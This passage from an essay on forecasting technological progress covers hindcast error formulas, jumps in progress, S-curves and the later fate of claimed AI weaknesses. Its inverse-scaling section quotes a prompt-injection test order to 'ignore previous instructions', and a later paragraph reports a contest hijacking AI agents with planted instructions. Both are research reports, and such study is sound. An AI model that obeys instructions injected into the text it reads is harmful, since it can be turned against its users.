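| 5 | 61 | 1.5 | 40–91 | 11% |
| 10 | 37 | 2.0 | 19–72 | 7% |
| 20 | 14 | 3.2 | 4–43 | 4% |

In the first two or three years, the noise is larger than the projected improvement. After that, the forecaster can be increasingly sure that the technology will be cheaper, but less and less sure by how much. The ten-year forecast is accurate to within about a factor of two. The twenty-year forecast is still useful for predicting the direction of change, but it cannot distinguish between the cost halving and the cost falling by a factor of twenty.

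Dividing the log error by *r* gives an error of about four years of progress for a five-year forecast and about twelve for a twenty-year forecast. A trend like this is therefore a poor basis for predicting the year in which a technology will reach some level, even when the forecaster is right that it will get there.

Real errors are larger than the basic formula suggests, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond found that allowing for this roughly doubles the squared error. In the example, the typical error becomes a factor of 1.7 at five years and 4.7 at twenty, and the chance that the cost has not fallen after twenty years rises from 4% to 10%. The projected improvement exceeds the typical error only after about six years. The forecaster also has to estimate volatility from the same short record, which multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* −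 3), where *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. This factor is about 1.3 for ten changes and 2 for five.

With those corrections, the formula predicted well how errors grow as forecasts look further ahead. Farmer and Lafond tested it on 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each made from only five yearly changes. They had chosen the strength of the runs to match the size of the errors, so this tests how the errors grow more than how big they are. Hindcasts more than eleven years ahead showed some sign of overestimating progress. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to sixteen yearly changes, so older data did not generally make forecasts worse.

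Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors had an improvement rate *r* of 0.50 and a volatility *K* of 0.24, while DNA sequencing had 0.84 and 0.83. Given ten years of data, the typical five-year error under the basic formula is a factor of 1.9 for transistors and nearly 10 for sequencing. At sequencing's rate of improvement, a factor of ten is less than three years of progress. A forecast for a fast-moving technology can therefore be wrong by a large factor about the level it will reach and still be fairly close about when it will reach that level.

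### The technologies that did not improve

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. That left the 53 used in the hindcasts. They judged each technology on its whole record, including the years that the hindcasts would then forecast, so a forecaster partway through a record could not have made the same selection. The formula can therefore be used to estimate how far to trust the trend of an improving technology, but not how often a technology that seems to be improving turns out not to be.

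The costs of three sources of electricity have followed very different trends. After inflation, the price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years and ended roughly where it began. The cost of American nuclear power rose by a factor of two or three. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330, from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

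Nuclear and solar power started at almost the same time. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. Anyone comparing the two technologies then would have thought nuclear power a much safer bet. A measured trend would have been a better guide, once one existed. Since 1980 the price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year, with a volatility of 0.15, the same values as in the worked example. Using 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

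They also show how to estimate the chance that an inferior technology will overtake a better one. Suppose a rival costs a third as much as solar panels and its price never changes. On the central forecast, the panels would take ln 3 ÷ 0.10, or about eleven years, to match that price. By their formula, the panels have about a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after eleven and 78% after twenty. Estimating the early car's chance of overtaking the horse would have required a similar record of how fast cars were improving.

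The way coal power stations work also limits how far the cost of their electricity can fall, whatever the past trend in that cost. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost, so even if stations cost nothing to build and run, the electricity would still cost about 40% of what it does now. Typical stations turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity. If engineers also doubled that share, stations would need half as much fuel, and the cost would fall to about 20% of today's. This limit applies only while the price of coal stays where it has been.

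### Jumps, and records that then stood

In a random-walk model, every surprise is an ordinary shock. AI Impacts searched for surprises too large to fit that description, as Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Its researchers looked at 38 trends and measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to get as far. They found ten events that clearly equaled more than a century of earlier progress. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, the first of which were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Earlier explosives had reached about twice the power of TNT.

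About a third of the trends had at least one jump of this size. The chance of one in any given year was about 0.1%, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of the measured progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked many of the trends hoping to find jumps.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how a jump can come out of steady progress. It averaged 106 knots, about four times the record for an ocean liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts this as about 350 years of progress at the previous rate. As Grace points out, the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already do about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the record liner of 1909, but early planes flew only hundreds of feet. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly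 the 1,600 miles until 1919. Someone who followed the range and speed of aircraft could have seen the jump coming, even though extending the trend for ships would have missed it.

A jump often marks the start of faster progress. The rate of improvement changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider further fast progress more likely soon afterwards.

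But extrapolating over longer periods can go badly wrong, as it would have with the land speed record. AI Impacts (2019) found that the record was rising by 1.8 miles an hour a year just before jet-powered cars took over, and by 164 miles an hour a year from then until 1965. Extending the faster rate to 1997 would have added more than 5,000 miles an hour to the record, but the actual record that year, set in a jet-powered car, was 763 miles an hour. Nobody has come close to it since, according to Schoenbaum (2026).

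Airspeed records followed a similar course. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour a year until the mid-1950s and by 129 a year from 1956 to 1965. An American spy plane set the last record in the series in 1976, and Cassita (2026), in *Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird*, still calls it the fastest plane in the world. The same type of plane has held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing since 1974.

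Progress in these records sometimes stalled because people had stopped trying very hard, rather than because they had reached a physical limit. In 1979 a crew set a new transatlantic speed record for subsonic airliners in an aircraft built in 1965. AI Impacts infers from the captain's description that the attempt was fairly spontaneous, so someone could probably have done it years earlier. Progress was smoother during the long era of ocean liners, when companies competed for an unofficial prize for the fastest crossing.

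Lack of demand also explains much of the history of the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Egyptian pyramids raised the height of the tallest structures from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres in little more than a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

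The *Great Eastern* also shows why forecasters should be careful in choosing a curve. Against a straight line or steady percentage growth, its size was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing that way, so a forecaster who trusted the better-fitting curve would have accounted for the *Great Eastern* but been wrong about the ships that followed.

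Most of the hindcasts above concern cost, but newer evidence covers performance. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses about 1.7 million catalogue entries for electronic components to trace the best performance available each year. It examines 29 measures in detail and counts a gain of more than 26% between observations as a substantial advance. In 78% of cases the advance lasted a single year. Over three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average. Part of that follows from the method, since periods selected because they begin with an advance will have a large first-year gain.

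They then tried to predict the next advance for 204 measures. Adding twenty indicators about the products on sale and the companies making them did not improve forecasts based on past performance alone. If AI progress is this uneven, a year or two without improvement on a task is weak evidence of a barrier. In the earlier example, where two generations of models made no progress on a task, such unevenness would be a reason to put the chance of seeing no progress without a barrier well above 20%.

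### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

It is tempting to fit an S-curve to a growing trend and read off the level where it will stop. Before the midpoint of the curve, this hardly ever works. With an adjustable ceiling, the logistic formula that Nakicenovic fitted to cars and horses is

*y* = *C*/(1 + *A*e^(−*kt*)),

where *C* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth and *A* sets the starting point. While *y* is still far below the ceiling, the 1 in the denominator barely matters, and the formula is close to (*C*/*A*)e^(*kt*). Early data can therefore pin down *C* divided by *A*, but not *C* itself. Doubling both leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged.

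The table shows three hypothetical technologies. The first doubles each year at first and has a ceiling of 100. The second grows by 90% a year at first and has a ceiling of 1,000. The third grows by 90% a year forever.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
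| 5 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| 6 | 39 | 47 | 48 |
| 8 | 72 | 150 | 175 |
| 10 | 91 | 389 | 631 |

Up to year five, the second and third technologies stay within about 5% of the first. If the measurements are off by 5%, no statistical method can distinguish the three using data from those years. By year ten, the second is more than four times as high as the first. The first technology's slowdown becomes too large to mistake for noise only around the time it passes its midpoint of 50, between years six and seven.

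When a forecaster fits a curve to five years of growth, whether the forecast shows a plateau depends mostly on the choice between an S-curve and an exponential. The Pennsylvania researchers who predicted a plateau in AI's time horizon ran into this problem by fitting an S-curve.

Sometimes a trend's upper limit is known from facts outside the data. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier gives the example of smartphone adoption in the United States, where growth had to slow because there are only so many adults to buy a phone. Adoption cannot exceed 100%, but no comparable limit is known for how good a phone can get. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* describes the common mistake of assuming that a technology has stopped improving because it has filled its market.

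Forecasts of adoption can be quite good. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested a more flexible S-curve than the one above on past data. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the truth, even decades ahead and when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level. This is the strongest evidence against being too pessimistic about forecasting with S-curves.

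However, all 120 technologies were mature, so the test left out any that reached what looked like 5% and then died out. The forecast range also remains wide for technologies that are still growing. Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast with 90% confidence that solar panels will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year in 2050, a sixteenfold range. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are observed regularities, and that treating them as laws can make a contested process look inevitable.

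### From prices to abilities

Research on hindcasts is more than a decade old, and much of it comes from one group at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews the group's work on performance curves, which track a technology's cost or performance over time. The models in the main tests above track cost, which makes them awkward to apply to AI.

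The formula carries over most naturally to the price of a fixed service, such as answering a given set of questions to a given standard, because a price can keep halving and each halving means the same thing. It suits test scores less well because they cannot go above 100%, and a rise from 10% to 20% may be much easier or much harder to achieve than one from 80% to 90%. Some of AI's weaknesses, such as failing to notice its own mistakes, have no agreed unit of measurement. Even for prices, a short record is a serious problem. With only three yearly changes (*m* = 3), the denominator of the factor (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) is zero, and the expected squared error is infinite.

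Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of figures for both cost and production, and otherwise took whatever they could find. A product that improved quickly for four years and then disappeared would not be in their data. Forecasters don't know whether a young technology will last ten years, so error estimates from this sample are probably too small for young technologies.

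The 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are also not much like AI. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical figures come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, a year before the oil crisis pushed up the price of the raw material for plastics. The hindcasts for those products therefore don't cover the largest shock of the period.

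Better data may come from INET Oxford, which plans a public collection of figures on how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve. Researchers will still have to wait until the series are long enough to test forecasts against, because testing a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes takes at least fifteen years of data.

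## What became of the weaknesses AI was said to have

Few of AI's weaknesses have been measured every year over a long period, so nobody can test forecasts of most of them against past data, as Farmer and Lafond did for the cost of solar panels. But critics have named particular failures at particular dates, and anyone can look up what happened next. These cases test extrapolation only when the critic predicted that the failure would last, rather than just reporting it.

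| Weakness | Year and kind of claim | Early result | Later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2010, a test of understanding | Near chance (2016) | 90% (2019) | Pretrained language models |
| Everyday reasoning, GPT-2 | 2020, a call for other methods | 0 of 9 chosen failures | 5 to 7 of 9 (2022) | Larger models, more training |
| Everyday reasoning, GPT-3 | 2020, general doubt | 0 of 6 chosen failures | 4.5 of 6 (2022) | Further training |
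| Object on a pushed table | 2022, "never" from text | No score | Correct (2023) | Larger models, more training |
| Composing images | 2022, a three-year bet | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2025) | Language models that draw |
| Reversal curse | 2023, report | 33% backwards, 79% forwards | Remains in ordinary training | Search and prompts get round it |
| Counting letters | 2024, report | Wrong on "strawberry" | Mostly right, with lapses (2025) | Reasoning before answering |
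| Irrelevant details in sums | 2024, report | Falls of up to 65% | 17.5% for the best model tested | Reasoning before answering |
| Very long puzzles | 2025, report | Near zero | Solved by program (2025) | Tools |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | 2026, AI would need more moves than people | Under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (2026) | New model, better memory |

These ten cases can't tell us how often AI weaknesses disappear. They are famous, and several are famous because later models overturned them.

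### Passing a test without the ability

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2010 as a test of whether a program understands language. One of them reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The question is what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so a program that relies on clues there would give the same answer to both versions and should do no better than chance.

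*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces how AI systems' scores on the challenge rose. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance, 57.1%, to 2018. Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November.

A forecaster in 2018 would have seen eight years with almost no progress. A flat trend is normally better evidence of a barrier than a single failure is, but this one was misleading because it mostly reflected methods that researchers were about to abandon. The language models that later succeeded had hardly existed before 2018.

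"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", by Vid Kocijan and co-authors including Gary Marcus and two of the test's creators, concludes that solving the test does not show common sense. That doubt was raised before the test was solved. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the creators, Ernest Davis, that the challenge would inspire clever tricks "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The test's rules were also hard to enforce. Simple word statistics were not supposed to be enough to solve a schema, but whether they were depended on the body of text used to compute them. In 2015 Davis wrote 60 more schemas and never published them. A current model's score on those would be better evidence of its ability than its score on the public set.

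Something similar happened with theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, reports that GPT-3 answered 40% of the classic test questions correctly and GPT-4 95%, although nobody had designed them to have this ability. Michal Kosinski, the psychologist who ran those tests, published a stricter version in 2024 that required a model to get several variations of each story right, including ones in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 scored 75% on this version, so most of the gain remained.

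### What retesting old failures can show

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 by having it continue short passages. When a passage put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed a passage about a person who grew up in Mykonos by making them fluent in Creole. Marcus argued that the model predicted words without keeping track of what happened to things. He wrote that neural networks had shown much the same problems nearly 25 years earlier, when they learned from 8 million times less data, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

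In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts on a later version of GPT-3 and judged that it got between five and seven right. He also tried a similar example of his own alongside each, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's wording, and found no sign that it had. He then tested the newer version on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in Marcus and Davis's *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), and scored it 4.5 out of six.

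Retesting only the failures exaggerates improvement, as Davis pointed out, because it misses questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Chance can also look like improvement, because language models choose words partly at random and may fail a prompt once and pass it the next time. GPT-3 got 71 of Marcus and Davis's 157 prompts right, or 45%. If its failures had been due only to chance, an unchanged model would be expected to get 2.7 of the six retested prompts right on a second attempt, and would get four or more right about a quarter of the time. The failures were surely not all due to chance, but six prompts are too few to measure much.

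The original prompts were biased the other way, against GPT-3. In an account quoted by Gwern, an independent writer on AI, Marcus and Davis said they tried candidate prompts on a game that ran on GPT-3 and threw out those the game handled well, without recording how many. They called their totals "essentially meaningless".

Davis reran the whole set, which is a fairer test. Marcus reports in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that the newer model gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some old mistakes, but also made new ones. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. He had claimed only that particular flaws would disappear, and in 2023 GPT-4 did handle nearly all the old prompts.

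The two forecasts are compatible. Specific failures usually didn't last long, but it has been possible to find some failure in every model so far. The same is true of people, so finding one is little evidence about a model unless someone records how hard it was to find. Marcus came close to proposing such a measure when he acknowledged that breaking GPT-4 might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one.

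In early 2022, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" would not learn it. The next year, GPT-4 could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

By then a transcript of LeCun explaining the example was on the internet, so it had become a poor test. But current models also answer versions with other objects and surfaces. LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn a rule only if a text states it. Stories about waiters with trays and children with sledges contain the rule's consequences without stating it. His wider argument for world models does not depend on the example, because a correct sentence about a table does not show that a model can predict the results of actions well enough to guide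 a robot's arm.

### Three years of a bet on pictures

In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to go away within a few months. One of his readers, Vitor, thought solving them would be as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five prompts. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best model could draw at least three of the five scenes correctly in every detail, given ten attempts at each.

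DALL-E 2 got none of the five pictures right. After three months, Alexander claimed that Google's Imagen had won him the bet, but outside judges accepted only one of its pictures. In January 2024 they accepted two from DALL-E 3. In December 2024 Imagen 3 got three right by Alexander's own count in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, and four according to *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. In June 2025 GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt, and the bet's official judge agreed that Alexander had won.

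Vitor was wrong, but Alexander's first guess of a few months was not very good either. Reaching three out of five took about thirty months, and progress was gradual.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result of the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. It correctly drew another scene he tried, in which a scientist at a nightclub balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee. The model had therefore learned more than the five published scenes, but it failed when objects had unusual parts. Alexander also found a longer prompt that it could not draw correctly. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be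 easy to find at the end of 2027.

New tests from 2026 support him so far. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests image models near the limits of their ability. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 out of 100 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking, while an earlier model in the same series scored 5.5 and 15.3. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) declines to rely on two older tests, GenEval and DPG-Bench, because scores are close to saturation and the rankings can differ widely from people's preferences. The same weakness therefore looks nearly solved on the old tests but mostly unsolved on GenOlympiad, which uses deliberately hard cases.

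In *GenOlympiad*, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. A smaller rewriting model made almost no difference. Much of the failure was in working out what the prompt required, which fits Alexander's 2022 guess that a better language model would fix most of these mistakes.

### Failures with a known cause

Knowing why a system fails is often more useful than a score for predicting whether the weakness will last. At a 2025 public lecture, *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan and Mitchell discussed ChatGPT's inability to draw a room without an elephant. The chatbot sent the request to a separate image generator and could not see the result. In the week or so before the lecture, Google and OpenAI had released systems in which the language model made the image itself, and Narayanan had read that these did not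 have the problem.

The cause of letter-counting errors has been harder to remove. In 2024 users noticed that leading chatbots counted only two r's in "strawberry". A language model receives text as tokens, which usually contain several letters, so it does not receive the spelling directly. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, could work around this by spelling the word out and then counting. But models still received text as tokens, so the error could return when they answered without reasoning. In August 2025 users got GPT-5 to say that "blueberry" has three b's when it answered this way.

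The reversal curse is similar. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Training a model to complete "Tom Cruise's mother is" with her name does little to help it produce his name when given hers. Models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, and other researchers have reduced the problem by adding reversed text to the training data. The problem persists under ordinary training, though someone whose chatbot can search the web may never notice it.

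GSM-Symbolic, the Apple study behind Mitchell's kiwi example, retested models on school maths problems from a public test with the names and numbers changed. Most models did somewhat worse than on the originals. Adding an irrelevant remark cut accuracy by up to 65%, but by only 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Critics replied that school maths problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so it may be reasonable for a model to treat every number as relevant. Separately, in 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of the same test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on them, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the strongest models scored about the same.

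Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made a stronger claim. Reasoning models solved small versions of several puzzles, then collapsed to almost zero on larger ones. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of completing the puzzle without a slip is

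*p*^(2ⁿ − 1).

At *p* = 0.999, that is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. A very small, constant error rate can therefore produce a collapse without any sudden limit on reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, the models wrote one. Output limits do not explain every failure, however. At roughly ten tokens a move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well within a limit of 64,000. Apple's researchers had also found that one model made about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river crossing, a puzzle that was probably less common in its training data. A constant error rate cannot account for that difference. The experiment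 showed that the models were unreliable on unfamiliar puzzles, but its most dramatic result was partly due to requiring them to write out every move.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute. Scores fell back to single figures on a harder version released in March 2025, but the best models passed 50% before the end of the year.

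ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In 160 replays, the models often worked out what one action did but still misunderstood the game as a whole.

Later in the year, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With OpenAI's tools, it also keeps its earlier reasoning. The difference was largest at the "low" reasoning setting, where the model scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% with OpenAI's tools. Much of the model's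 apparent lack of intelligence was therefore due to its limited memory between moves.

The test's makers expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. They set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. With its earlier reasoning available, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

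Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because these games came from a set that ARC Prize does not publish. The public games are a weaker test because a system's designers can study them first. A system called Tycho had already scored 100% on those in July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Astra wrote the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. This counts against the view that a language model cannot form a working model of an unfamiliar world. But each game has fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance events, so it is much more orderly than an everyday setting such as a kitchen. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of human-level intelligence, and said when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove it.

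### When larger models did worse

Every case so far began with a low score. A score that falls as models get larger seems to justify a gloomier forecast, because anyone who extends the trend expects the next model to do even worse. In 2022 the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize invited the public to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. They tested the entries on models whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, including some that entrants could not access, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one company's models. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. No task won one of the larger prizes, partly because none showed serious practical harm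 convincingly enough.

In some of the tasks, an instruction conflicts with something the model has strongly memorized. In Memo Trap, the user asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", but larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder". In Redefine, the user says that π now stands for 462 and asks for the first digit of π. In other tasks, the models seemed to copy common human reasoning mistakes or to follow an accidental pattern in their examples.

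The remaining explanation is the most useful for forecasting. A task may contain an easier one that distracts from it. The task NeQA asks whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. A weak model guesses. A better one connects beagles with dogs, misses the "not" and confidently gives the wrong answer. Let *t* be the chance that a model does the whole task and *d* the chance that, when it doesn't, it does the easier task instead. If it does neither, it guesses between two answers. Its expected score is

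*S* = *t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*)/2.

In an invented example, a small model with *t* and *d* both at zero scores 50%, while a medium one with *t* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.8 scores 19%, even though it is better at both tasks. Extrapolating that fall would predict an even lower score for a large model, but one with *t* = 0.9 and *d* = 1 scores 90%.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the prize tasks. The largest PaLM model used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Results for GPT-4 on six of the tasks came later.

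| Task | As PaLM grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Fell, then rose | 100% |
| Sig Figs | Fell, then rose | – |
| Modus Tollens | Fell, then partly recovered | Near perfect |
| Memo Trap | Fell, then partly recovered | Below chance |
| NeQA | Fell, then partly recovered | – |
| Resisting Correction | Fell, then partly recovered | – |
| Repetitive Algebra | Rose | Near perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Fell | Good |
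| Pattern Match Suppression | Fell | Mixed |
| Redefine | Fell | – |
| Prompt Injection | Fell | – |

PaLM reversed the decline on six of the eleven tasks and showed no decline on a seventh. But on four of those six, the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest, and Wei and colleagues warn that a reversal does not mean a task is solved. Including a single worked example in the prompt ended the steady decline on the remaining four tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well raised accuracy on Modus Tollens to almost 100% at every model size.

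The most striking reversal was on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge from the odds whether a bet was sensible, ignoring whether it won. Accuracy fell across three increasingly large versions of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. Training on the published tasks is unlikely to explain the jump, because most of GPT-4's training text dates from before the contest.

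On Memo Trap, by contrast, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. On Prompt Injection, models in the contest had improved with size and then got worse. The task is to copy out a sentence even when it contains an order, such as to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The weakest models could not copy reliably, somewhat better ones could, and the strongest followed the order instead of copying it. McKenzie and colleagues singled this out as a weakness likely to keep growing with scale unless developers trained models to tell instructions apart from other text.

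This list is the nearest thing to a fair sample of AI weaknesses, because the organisers fixed it before anyone knew how larger models would do on the tasks. Of the six tasks with GPT-4 results, GPT-4 did well on four, had mixed results on one and was worse on one. A falling trend was therefore a poor reason to expect a further fall, but it would also have been wrong to expect a recovery on every task. *Emergent inabilities* (2023) similarly cautions optimists that performance on a familiar test may suddenly drop as models grow.

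Inverse scaling has not disappeared since. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which small models consistently beat large ones, scoring 66% on average against 42% for the large models. Part of that gap comes from selecting the problems where small models did better. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model that reads both images and text did worse than a smaller one. When both models reasoned step by step, the typical gap vanished and the larger model moved ahead in 101 cases, but it remained clearly behind in 96. The study covered only models with downloadable weights, so its results may not apply to the strongest systems.

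### What has persisted or only shrunk

False statements have become less common where developers have taught models to decline. In a comparison of short factual questions that OpenAI published in September 2025, the older o4-mini answered almost all of them and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The share of correct answers hardly changed, from 24% to 22%, so the improvement came from admitting ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues' trade-off between answering more and erring less would suggest. Progress has not been steady. On OpenAI's test of questions about people, o1 made false claims 16% of the time and its successor o3 33% of the time. Narayanan and Mitchell remark that courts have punished many lawyers for citing cases that chatbots invented, and that the press now reports this less because it has become so common.

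Models also remain brittle when someone is trying to mislead them, and the forecast about prompt injection has held up fairly well. In a public contest that Zou and colleagues described in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 AI agents with planted instructions. More than 60,000 succeeded. That is only about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying. Larger or more capable models were not much safer. This weakness differs from the trophy and fox examples because people are constantly looking for new attacks, so fixing the known ones does little to remove it.

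AI's difficulty learning from few examples persists in training, where models still need enormous amounts of data. Mitchell cites an estimate that ChatGPT trained on 5,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered. Once trained, however, a model can learn some new tasks quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did in games where it needed fewer actions than people. Anyone forecasting that AI will fail at a job because it learns slowly therefore has to specify which kind of learning the job requires.

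A related weakness is that models still learn poorly after deployment. Most models' internal numbers stay fixed after release, and Mitchell describes each conversation as a clean slate unless the system can consult a lasting record. Notes and stored conversations help a good deal, as the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups show. But a record helps only if the model finds the right entry and applies it, whereas a person who has done a job for a year has usually got better at it without looking anything up. The reversal curse suggests that further training on new facts would not fully solve the problem, since the model may then know each fact in only one direction.

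Physical dexterity has improved least. Robots can now outrun people on a prepared track, but housework is much harder for them. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set robots 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, and the winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Simulated kitchens also leave out much of the difficulty of real ones. No one can publish a solution for handling a wet plate, and a robot that drops one cannot try again with the same plate.

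## What measured AI trends can be projected to show

Forecasters extrapolate from records of AI performance in software, mathematics and text prediction, where a computer can easily score the results. There is no long record of how well robots wash dishes, for example. The debate centers on METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss. In 2026, these three measures gave conflicting evidence about whether AI progress was speeding up.

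### Time horizons

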